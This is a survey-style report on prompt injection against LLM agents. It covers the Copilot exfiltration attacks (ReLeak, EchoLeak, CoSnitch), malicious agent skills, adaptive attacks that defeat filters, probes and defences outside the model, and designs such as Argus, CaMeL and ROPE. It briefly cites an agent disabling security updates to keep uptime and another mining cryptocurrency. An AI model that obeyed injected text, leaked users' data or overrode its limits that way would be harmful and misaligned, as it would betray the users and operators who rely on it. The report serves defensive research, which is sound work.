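In the most recent case, made public in December, researchers at Cato AI Labs found three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, which they named ReLeak. As with EchoLeak, the email stayed in the inbox until Copilot retrieved it for an ordinary request. The data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented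 a block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, but the block failed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, presents ReLeak as a hacking campaign, but Cato knows of no use by attackers.

### Third-party tools and patching

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend allowing only approved versions of approved tools from verified suppliers. They warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. They also recommend writing tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because models choose persuasively described tools more often.

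Agents that install their own extensions can install malicious ones. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious OpenClaw extensions, called "skills". Marketplaces offer over a million skills, too many to vet by hand. A review also reveals less about a skill than about an ordinary program, because a skill is mostly a written description of how to reach a goal. The model decides which tools to call when it uses the skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different contexts.

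Vetting tools blocks attacks in which a supplier hides instructions in a tool's description. It does not stop the attack on the email assistant, because none of the assistant's three tools is malicious. A search tool can also return a page that an attacker wrote after the tool was approved.

Patching fixes known flaws in the software around the model. By May 2026, OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue in about six months, five of them critical. NCSC-IE names slow patching as one of the main risks once a system is in use. An agent can itself cause the delay, as in the Five Eyes agencies' example of an agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

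The email assistant may be vulnerable even if its database and mail server have no flaws to patch. The weakness is in how the model handles text, and no vendor has an update that removes it. New attacks on Copilot have kept appearing, including EchoLeak in 2025 and the Bing route in June 2026. In August the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that used malicious links and planted false entries in Copilot's long-term memory, as described in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers, and fixed the three ReLeak routes between 17 September and 15 November. Each repair was worth making because it closed a route that any attacker could have copied, but a firm that uses Copilot cannot assume that a fully patched system is safe from the next email.

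### Logging, monitoring and incident response

The agencies recommend recording an agent's tool calls, memory and internal reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs, and comparing its behaviour with a baseline. They admit that this is difficult because the logs are large and repetitive, agents can work faster than people can watch them, and tools may act outside the part of the system the organisation monitors.

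A general anomaly detector would probably miss the attack on the email assistant, because the assistant routinely looks up records and sends messages. A rule written for this assistant could catch the attack by raising an alert whenever the assistant opens a record that does not belong to the sender, or opens several records for one email. Ordinary database logs do not link each lookup to the email that caused it, so the firm would need a log that does. If the alert arrives after the message has been sent, the firm learns of the theft too late to prevent it.

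NCSC-IE surveyed Irish public bodies and found that few had any monitoring specific to AI, and that they struggled to find staff who could manage AI security risks. Conventional monitoring still has some value. Network monitoring, for example, exposed the agent that was mining cryptocurrency.

Incident response limits how long an attack continues. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and being able to restore an earlier, known-good version. For the email assistant, the first step would be to disable the sending tool. Staff could still read the mailbox and answer customers themselves.

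Some of the usual incident response steps need changing. Replacing stolen keys, a standard step after a breach, doesn't stop a prompt injection, because the attack never needed the keys and the malicious email is still in the mailbox, where the assistant may read it again. If the assistant has long-term memory, responders have to search that for planted instructions too. Investigators depend on a stored copy of the full context window, because an agent can act differently on identical input and they may be unable to reproduce what happened. Responders also can't recall customer records that the assistant has already emailed.

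The table sets each control against the attack on the email assistant.

| Control | Attack step affected | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities, short-lived credentials | None directly; limits later use of a stolen key | The assistant uses its own valid key for the attacker |
| Least privilege | Looking up other customers' records | Powers and data that the task itself requires |
| Per-request authorisation | Each database or sending call | Approves the call unless the rule considers whose email prompted it |
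| Segmentation | Moving on to billing or other systems | Systems the assistant must reach, and shared stores |
| Sandboxing | Running malicious code from an attachment | Misuse of approved tools; escapes |
| Outbound limits | Sending the records out | Replies to the attacker; trusted services that relay data |
| Vetting of tools | None here; blocks malicious tools and tool descriptions | Hostile content that an honest tool returns |
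| Patching | None here; closes known routes in the surrounding software | The model's handling of instructions; routes not yet found |
| Logging and monitoring | Detecting unusual lookups and messages | Normal-looking entries; alerts that come too late |
| Incident response | Repeated attempts and continuing loss | Data already sent; instructions left in mail or memory |

Least privilege and request checks that factor in the sender do the most to prevent this theft, and both require the firm to know exactly what the assistant's job is. The agencies also recommend filters that scan for malicious instructions, but those act on the email's content and raise different questions about reliability.

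### Enforcement in the operating-system kernel

A sandbox sets the same boundaries for an agent whatever its task. Researchers have recently tried to set the boundaries according to the user's request and enforce them in the kernel. A program must make a system call to the kernel whenever it opens a file, starts another program or makes a network connection. A coding agent must make these calls to carry out an injected instruction, however the attacker words it.

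An earlier system, *ActPlane* (2026), enforced policies at this level. On 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. It increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%. It targets rules about system events and sequences of events, which made up 45% of the policies in its dataset. The agent can declare some of the policies while it runs, so injected text could influence those policies.

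*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, a system designed to remove that weakness. Argus takes the task only from channels the user controls, such as the keyboard. A language model that sees only the user's request lists the files and hosts named in it, and Argus discards any that do not appear word for word in the request. The request and an administrator's list of trusted sites and folders together determine what the agent may do.

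Argus then pauses any operation that could do harm outside the task, such as sending data, changing files outside the working folder or deleting existing files. Ordinary software checks the operation against the permissions. If they do not cover it, a second language model judges whether it fits the task. Argus also tracks sensitive data. For example, it marks a process that reads a password file, and the mark passes to any process or file that receives its data. A marked process may send data only to destinations the user named, unless the second model approves.

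Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and a file it reads contains an instruction to upload the user's cloud credentials. Argus lets the agent edit the code and download a package from an approved site. If the agent reads the credentials and passes them to an upload program, Argus stops that program but leaves the agent running so it can return to the test. Argus ends the session after ten such interventions.

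The researchers built a benchmark of 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless tasks, in which agents ran real commands. They ran each scenario five times per model and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. They looked for concrete evidence of success, such as a file the attack created, rather than relying on Argus's assessment of itself.

| Model | Attacks succeeding without Argus | Attacks succeeding with Argus | Harmless tasks that raised an alarm |
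|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The 38.9% figure for GPT-5.1 is slightly low because it includes 15 attempts to disable Argus, all of which failed. The other attack percentages exclude those attempts, and without them the paper's detailed results give 44.1%. The reduction is still large, and the agents' average task completion rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

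Argus worked best against attacks that looked unlike normal work. When injected text told GPT-5.1 to run the attacker's commands, the attack succeeded in all 15 scenarios without Argus and in none with it. The other three models resisted all or nearly all of these attacks without Argus, so it could add little. Argus did much worse when attacks used ordinary searches, file reads and web requests. With Argus running, 12 of the 15 attacks that used search results to make GPT-5.1 leak data still succeeded. The permission checks are deterministic, meaning ordinary software enforces them whatever the model writes, but in these harder cases the decision often passed to the second language model, which can be wrong.

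There is little evidence on how Argus performs against attackers who know how it works, because the researchers wrote only six scenarios that probed its permission rules. With Argus running, three of the six succeeded against every model except Claude Opus 4.7. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, only two had succeeded without Argus. More reassuringly, no attack switched Argus off, because it runs outside the agent's reach.

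The system works only on Linux and follows a single agent's processes, so it cannot trace an attack that passes from one agent to another. Kashyap and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only authorised operations, such as writing false content into a file the user asked the agent to edit.

That exclusion covers much of what could happen to the email assistant. The assistant doesn't run an attacker's program, and the firm has to approve its connections to the database and the mail server. Argus also relies on a trusted user to set the task, but the assistant takes its tasks from anyone who emails it. If the firm gave Argus each incoming email as the user's request, an attacker could set the assistant's permissions by sending an email.

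## How much do model training and filters reduce the risk?

The controls in the previous section restrict what the email assistant can reach and do. Other defences act on the attacker's text or on the model that reads it. These probabilistic defences make a successful attack less likely but cannot rule it out. Developers usually measure them by attack success rate, which can be 1% in one test and over 95% in another for the same defence.

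### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. If a tester sends the assistant 200 hostile emails and it leaks records in response to ten, the rate is 5%. Some testers count scenarios instead of attempts. They give the attacker several tries at each goal and record a success if any try works, which usually produces a higher rate.

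If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, an attacker who sends 15 emails has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a developer's published safety report. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200, but the measured rate at 200 attempts was 78.6%. Probably some scenarios were easy to attack, while attacks on others failed however often the attacker tried. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

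It also matters whether the attacker knows the defence. A static test replays a fixed list of attacks, often older than the defence itself. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tailors the text to get past a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Ten were mainly for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack it thought most likely to work against each defence. The attacks came from automated methods and an online competition with more than 500 participants.

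Most of the defences kept attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In a subset of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario.

The researchers assumed a strong attacker, with ample computing power and sometimes access to a filter's internal scores. That is reasonable for someone who has chosen this firm as a target, though it overstates the threat from an opportunist. A stranger who emails the firm sees at most the assistant's reply, but if the firm uses a commercial model and filter, the stranger can buy both and practise in private.

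### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, requires no change to the model. Ordinary software puts markers around an email before it enters the context window. The system prompt tells the model to treat anything between the markers as data and ignore any instructions there. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

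Like role tags, the markers are only more tokens, and the model still processes every word between them. Nasr and colleagues tested both methods on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Success rates were as low as 1% for the benchmark's fixed attacks but above 95% for an adaptive attack. The same kinds of attack worked with and without these defences.

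Spotlighting also does little for newer models facing subtler attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested injections that tamper with how an agent carries out the user's task rather than replace it, as older attacks do. Spotlighting reduced the attacks' success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.6% to 18.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate fell by about one percentage point for DeepSeek V3.1 and did not fall at all for Kimi K2.5. The four models completed slightly more of their ordinary tasks with spotlighting than without, so a firm can add it without hurting task performance but should not expect much protection from it.

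### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train the model to treat marked text differently. They collect examples in which an instruction appears where it has no authority, such as inside a retrieved document, and train the model to ignore it and continue with the user's task.

Instruction-hierarchy training makes a model favour the system prompt and rank the user above text from tools. StruQ, a 2024 research design, instead gives data its own channel. A special separator marks where the data begins, and training teaches the model not to follow instructions that appear after it. Meta SecAlign applies similar training to models that work as agents.

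Training a model to resist prompt injection can fail when an attack differs from the training examples. Nasr and colleagues tried to make a model defended by StruQ print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task, and they succeeded in every case. The Meta SecAlign paper reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

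Nasr and colleagues leave open the possibility that training can help. They cite earlier work on image recognition, where training produced real robustness only if developers generated new attacks against the model throughout the process. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack they had used.

OpenAI now trains its models in roughly this way. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, so that it could find their weaknesses and train new models to resist such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injection attempts the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level.

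That is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it with GPT-Red's automated attacks and had used the same approach to train the model, so the training should work best against these attacks. Attacks written by outsiders are a harder test, and Astra's results on those were worse.

### Screening incoming text

A classifier, such as the one Microsoft placed in front of Copilot, is usually a small model separate from the main one. It scores how closely an email resembles an injection, and software blocks any email that scores above a threshold. Developers train classifiers on harmless text and known attacks, and a firm can put one in front of any model without altering that model.

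Nasr and colleagues attacked four classifiers with access to each one's verdict and confidence score. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

Many of the successful attacks used text with no obvious hostile intent, like the EchoLeak email that passed Microsoft's classifier. A classifier strict enough to catch such text would also block many genuine messages. For example, a message might say, "Please send the contract details to my accountant." Whether this is an attempted theft depends on who wrote it and whose contract it is, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

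Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary email, so even a small rate of false alarms matters. If ten of the 10,000 emails the assistant receives are attacks, a classifier that catches nine of them with a 1% false alarm rate would also flag about 100 genuine enquiries. An employee would have to read all the flagged emails, or about 100 customers would get no answer.

A detector called MELON checks what the text causes the model to do by running the model twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the model still makes one of the same tool calls, the tool results probably prompted it, and MELON reports an injection. MELON works better if the attacker does not know about the second run. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

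### Reducing tool results to the needed fields

Another approach tries to pass on only the data the agent needs, without having to recognise an attack. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) takes this approach because tools often return too much. An agent emailing a colleague needs one address, but the contacts tool may also return phone numbers, a description and comments, and an attacker could hide instructions in the free text.

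In this design, before the model receives a tool's result, it specifies which data the result should contain, in what format and within what limits. For example, a date might have to be in year-month-day form, and an age between 0 and 120. The model then extracts only the data that fits, and the agent never receives the rest.

For tasks that need free text, such as summarising an email, Yu and colleagues add a check similar to MELON's. The software first shows the text to the model separately and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software either rejects the text or has the model remove the passage that prompted the call. Otherwise, the text goes to the agent.

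On AgentDojo, with three open-weight models, the two steps together kept average attack success below 1%. Attacks succeeded 0.2 to 1 times for every 100 tasks completed, compared with 3 to 6 times for the best of the other defences. The agents completed only a moderate share of their tasks under attack, because filtering can also remove information they need.

The low rates come from tests of three fixed attacks, and MELON's results suggest how far they might rise against an attacker who knows about the check. Because an LLM does the extracting, the attacker's text still reaches a model before anything has removed it. A format check also cannot detect false data in the correct format, such as an attacker's bank account number in place of a supplier's.

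The method suits the email assistant poorly because a customer's question about her renewal date should make the model look up her record, and the check for tool calls would then flag her email as suspicious. The method would work better for an agent that takes only dates and amounts from invoices, particularly if ordinary software checked their formats.

### Reading the model's internal states

As an LLM processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it predicts the next token. A probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the results to give one score. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes used the hidden states from just before the model began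 its response.

The researchers used eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They tested each probe on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were not in its training data. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen injected case higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979.

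Models sometimes obeyed an injection even though their hidden states clearly distinguished it from clean text. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap". To narrow it, their software inserts a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe's score is high. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

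The probes also did well against two adaptive attacks, scoring at least 0.956 on both models tested. This is more encouraging than the results for classifiers, but neither attack was tuned against the probe the way Nasr and colleagues tuned theirs against each classifier. One attack searched for texts that hijacked the agent, without selecting those that also lowered the probe's score. The other added a sentence telling the model not to represent the injection internally. An attacker who tuned the text against the probe might do much better.

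A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. About a quarter of the test cases for one model, GLM-5.2, contained an injection, a far higher share than in a real mailbox. A firm that rents a closed model through an API normally cannot see the model's hidden states, but it may be able to run a small open model alongside and probe that instead. A probe on Qwen3-8B, which was given transcripts from other models, detected injections about as well as those models' own probes.

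### Results for current models

Published rates for models released or tested in 2026 range from zero to more than 70%, largely because the tests differ. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models, provided OpenAI's outside test, which used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026. *INFUSE* (2026) is an academic benchmark that covers models from several developers. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested LLMs on industrial paperwork containing injections, in tasks such as customs classification and quality-control inspection.

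| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
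| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tool use and computer use | 15 per scenario | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use, with safeguards | 15 per scenario | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Average of many models | Simulated agent tasks | Rate per run | 19.6% | *INFUSE* |
| Several models combined | Industrial documents | Rate per run | 65.1% | *When the Spec Sheet Lies* |

The setting affected Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks more than the safeguards did. It resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but failed most scenarios when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker had 200 tries. Willison reported no successes in 720 attempts against later Claude models, but that test also used a coding agent. A firm could not infer from either coding result how safely the model would handle customer email.

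GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% attack success rate is less than a third of its predecessor's, on attacks written by people rather than by OpenAI's own attacking model. But the competitions took place months before OpenAI released Astra in September, so the participants probably couldn't adapt their attacks to it. A determined attacker might succeed more than 8.5% of the time within 15 tries.

OpenAI also showed agents a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. It repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

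The industrial tests had the highest average attack success rate, and their most successful attacks needed no tool calls. Injections meant to make the model falsify information succeeded 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. Those meant to extract data succeeded 61% to 71% of the time. A defence that detects suspicious tool calls would miss a false value in a safety document.

Newer or more capable models are not always safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak model may resist some attacks only because it cannot carry out the attacker's instructions. The measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. The average was 19.6% when an LLM judged the runs and 15.4% when a rule-based check was applied to the outcomes.

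In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the lowest rate of successful attacks yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Simula objects in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and that the card reported this under a reassuring headline. Both can be right, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. Anthropic itself ranked Mythos 5 above one earlier model but below another on coding and computer-use safety.

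Comparing developers is harder still. Gray Swan has trained a model, Shade, to write injections for 85 recorded agent tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses this test, warns that Shade was trained by attacking Claude models. Its attacks may therefore work better against some models than others. Developers can also train on a public test until it stops being informative. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score near the maximum. Gray Swan publishes results for each model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

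### What a lower rate is worth

In his article for the NCSC, David C warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. The adaptive tests support him.

A firm still has reason to use model training and filters. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections that Google and Khodayari's team each found on the web were unsophisticated. Training also costs the firm nothing extra if it comes with the model.

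The benefit depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Suppose the email assistant receives 1,000 injection attempts a year, and OpenAI's two internal failure rates apply to each attempt independently. About 38 attempts would succeed at the 3.77% rate, compared with about two at 0.21%. If each success costs the firm one fraudulent refund of similar size, the model with the lower failure rate prevents about 94% of the loss.

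If a single successful attack can expose every customer's record, the firm needs to know the chance of at least one success in the year. Cutting the model's failure rate to one-eighteenth of what it was lowers that chance only from near certainty to 88%, so the firm should still expect a breach.

A lower success rate also forces the attacker to make more attempts, so the monitoring that David C suggests is more likely to catch the attack before it succeeds. That advantage disappears if the attacker has perfected the text on a private copy of the same system.

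David C describes the danger that a buyer will mistake a low rate of successful attacks for a guarantee and give the assistant more access because of it. For example, a firm might install a good filter and then let the assistant search all customer records instead of only the sender's. Its expected loss could then be higher than it was without the filter.

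## How can system design limit what an injected instruction can do?

Filters and training make the email assistant less likely to follow an injected instruction. Designers can also assume that it will sometimes follow one, and build the system so that doing so causes little harm. David C wants designers to focus more on this second approach, using deterministic controls on what the system can do.

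He passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An LLM should have no more privilege than the person whose text it is processing. A firm would not let a stranger query its customer database, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to query it either.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies an older version of the rule from computer security, the integrity model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. Under this model, a program that reads untrustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust and may not change anything at a higher level. An agent that has read an unknown web page would therefore lose the right to make a payment.

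Under this rule, the email assistant's access depends on who sent the email. For a verified customer's email, the model may look up only that customer's record, which is the same limit that least privilege sets. An unknown sender has no right to any record. If the context window holds text from both, the model should have only the rights they share, so it should not be able to look up any records.

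Applied strictly, the rule would prohibit much of what people want from agents, since a user often wants an agent to read outsiders' text and then act with the user's own privileges. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the slightly looser principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build agents on this principle, each of which makes the agent somewhat less general.

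### Fixing the plan before reading

The most restrictive of these patterns lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions. A shop's chatbot might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct her to the page for changing her password. The result goes to the customer without passing back through the model, so instructions hidden in it have no effect. However, the designers have to think of every useful action in advance, and the model can't reason about the results.

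A more permissive pattern, plan-then-execute, lets the model see the results of its tool calls but makes it commit to a list of calls first. Suppose a user asks an email and calendar assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. Before reading anything else, the model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. Software refuses any other call. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation cannot make the assistant forward the inbox, but it can change the contents of the email to John.

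An injection can use that remaining freedom to steal data. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, the plan properly includes searching her mailbox and sending the attacker a message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could steer the search towards sensitive information and hide the results in the reply as invisible characters.

### Separating two models

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes values between them.

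If a user wants a report sent to the person named in a note, the quarantined model finds the address in the note and the orchestrator stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then writes an instruction to send the report to VAR1. This model never receives the address, which the orchestrator fills in only when it calls the email tool. Hidden instructions in the note therefore cannot reach the model that has the tools.

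Attackers can still get the quarantined model to return their own address, and the orchestrator would send the report there. To prevent this, the software has to track where the address came from and check whether an address from that source is acceptable.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds that knowledge. Ma, Li and colleagues ran its published code and describe its design in *AutoDojo* (2026). The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and the quarantined model extracts information from untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its origin and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies written for that set of tools.

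For the John Doe request, the program might look like this:

```
events  = calendar.read("today")
summary = quarantined_model("List these by time", events)
email.send(to="john.doe@company.com", body=summary)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before the system reads any calendar entries. The interpreter runs the first line and labels the events as calendar data, some of it from outsiders who sent invitations. It then passes the events to the quarantined model, which summarizes them, and the summary inherits their labels. Before running the third line, the interpreter checks that the recipient's address came from the user and that John may read the contents. If both checks pass, it sends the email.

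An invitation containing an instruction to forward the schedule elsewhere may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, and no line of the program sends anything elsewhere. If the user had instead asked to send the schedule to an address given in an invitation, the system would label the address as coming from an outside source. A policy could then block the call or require the user to confirm it.

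CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text, however it is worded, cannot add a tool call to the program or send a value where the policies forbid. This guarantee holds only if the policies and labels are correct and the user has not pasted hostile text into the request.

CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two leaks in their own system, as Narisetty and colleagues recount. Both are side channels, which reveal a secret through a program's behaviour without the program sending it. In one, the program's visible behaviour depends on a private value, so an observer can infer it. In the other, the attacker triggers an error, and whether the program stops reveals information. Labels that track only copied data do not detect such leaks.

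With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who report these figures from the CaMeL paper, add that CaMeL used 2.7 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The drop in completed tasks was much larger with a weaker model. When Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini in *AGENTSYS*, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 63.5% to 30.0%. Weaker models probably struggle to write a correct program for data they have not seen.

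### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

AgentDojo also suits designs that plan first, because only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces a harder benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. Each task also includes a useful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first.

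CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models tested, while the undefended agents completed 10% to 60%. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's failure to its fixed program. The setup may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because, they said, it needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks.

Two other designs allow more flexibility. Progent derives rules about permitted tool calls from the user's request and can update them as the task proceeds. DRIFT starts with a plan and uses an LLM to judge whether a departure from it serves the user's request. On AgentDyn, Progent completed 3% to 25% of tasks and DRIFT 12% to 37%.

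Wen and colleagues' AgentSys lets the agent replan but keeps raw tool results out of its context window. As in Yu and colleagues' method, the agent specifies in advance which fields it needs and receives nothing else, but here a temporary worker agent extracts them. If the worker proposes a tool call with side effects, another model compares the call with the user's request without seeing the tool result.

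Isolating tool results helps partly because hostile text spends less time in the model's context. In undefended tasks that needed four tool calls, Wen and colleagues found that injections in the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time and those in the second 15.4%. An early injection stays in the context window and can influence every later step. Isolation without AgentSys's other checks cut attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 30.7% to 2.2%.

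The isolation is incomplete because the software checks only that the worker has returned correctly formatted data, so a field meant for a name can still contain an instruction. When another LLM repeatedly rewrote the attacks, their success rate rose from 0.8% to 2.1% overall and reached 6.9% on banking tasks. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL more than seven times as many.

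*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks the inputs to sensitive tool calls and leaves the agent's plan and the material it reads alone. People first review a list of the inputs that could cause harm, such as the payee of a transfer or the recipient of a file. For each task, an LLM that sees only trusted information decides where each of these values may come from. Acceptable sources include the user's request, messages from an authenticated sender the user named, and the user's own records. Before a sensitive call, ordinary software looks for the exact value in the permitted sources and blocks the call if it is not there.

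If a user asks the agent to summarise a document that Lily shared and email her the summary, ROPE accepts the address in Lily's authenticated email because the user named her. DRIFT failed this task because its plan contained a guessed address, and it then rejected the real one. ROPE also refuses some legitimate requests. In one test, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could have written it, so ROPE blocked the payment even though there was no attack.

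The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini against the benchmarks' fixed attack. The completion figures come from runs without attacks.

| Design | Benchmark | Attack success, undefended → defended | Tasks completed, undefended → defended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% | Wen and colleagues |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo | 30.7% → 1.3% | 63.5% → 58.5% | Wen and colleagues |
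| AgentSys | AgentDojo | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% | Wen and colleagues |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn | 49.6% → 3.2% | 46.7% → 18.3% | Ma and colleagues (*ROPE*) |
| ROPE | AgentDyn | 49.6% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 36.7% | Ma and colleagues (*ROPE*) |

ROPE had the best balance on the harder benchmark, but it relied on a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to choose the rules. With Gemini-3-Flash choosing them instead, attack success rose to 5.8%. When the rule-choosing model could not loosen any default rule, attack success fell to zero with every cheaper model tested, but the agent completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

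These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao co-wrote the AgentDyn, AutoDojo, AgentSys and ROPE papers, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers, who are partly testing their own designs. The fixed attack is also old. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted it in ten AgentDojo tasks, and none of the models tested followed it. They were more likely to act on an instruction attributed to another person in the user's world, such as one in the subject line of a friend's payment. With a recent model, a low score on the fixed attack may therefore reveal little about the defence.

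### Attacks adapted to defences outside the model

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, argued that defences outside the model had mostly been tested only against fixed attacks. Filters had also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to them. The LaunchSafe team therefore tested Progent with an attack written for it. One weak point is that Progent uses an LLM to update its rules based on tool results. The attack described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get this LLM to permit it.

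Progent's standard protection cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But task completion under attack fell from 45% to about 26%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a single handwritten attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the 2.6% rate may partly reflect a weak attack. LaunchSafe also builds its own products on this kind of defence.

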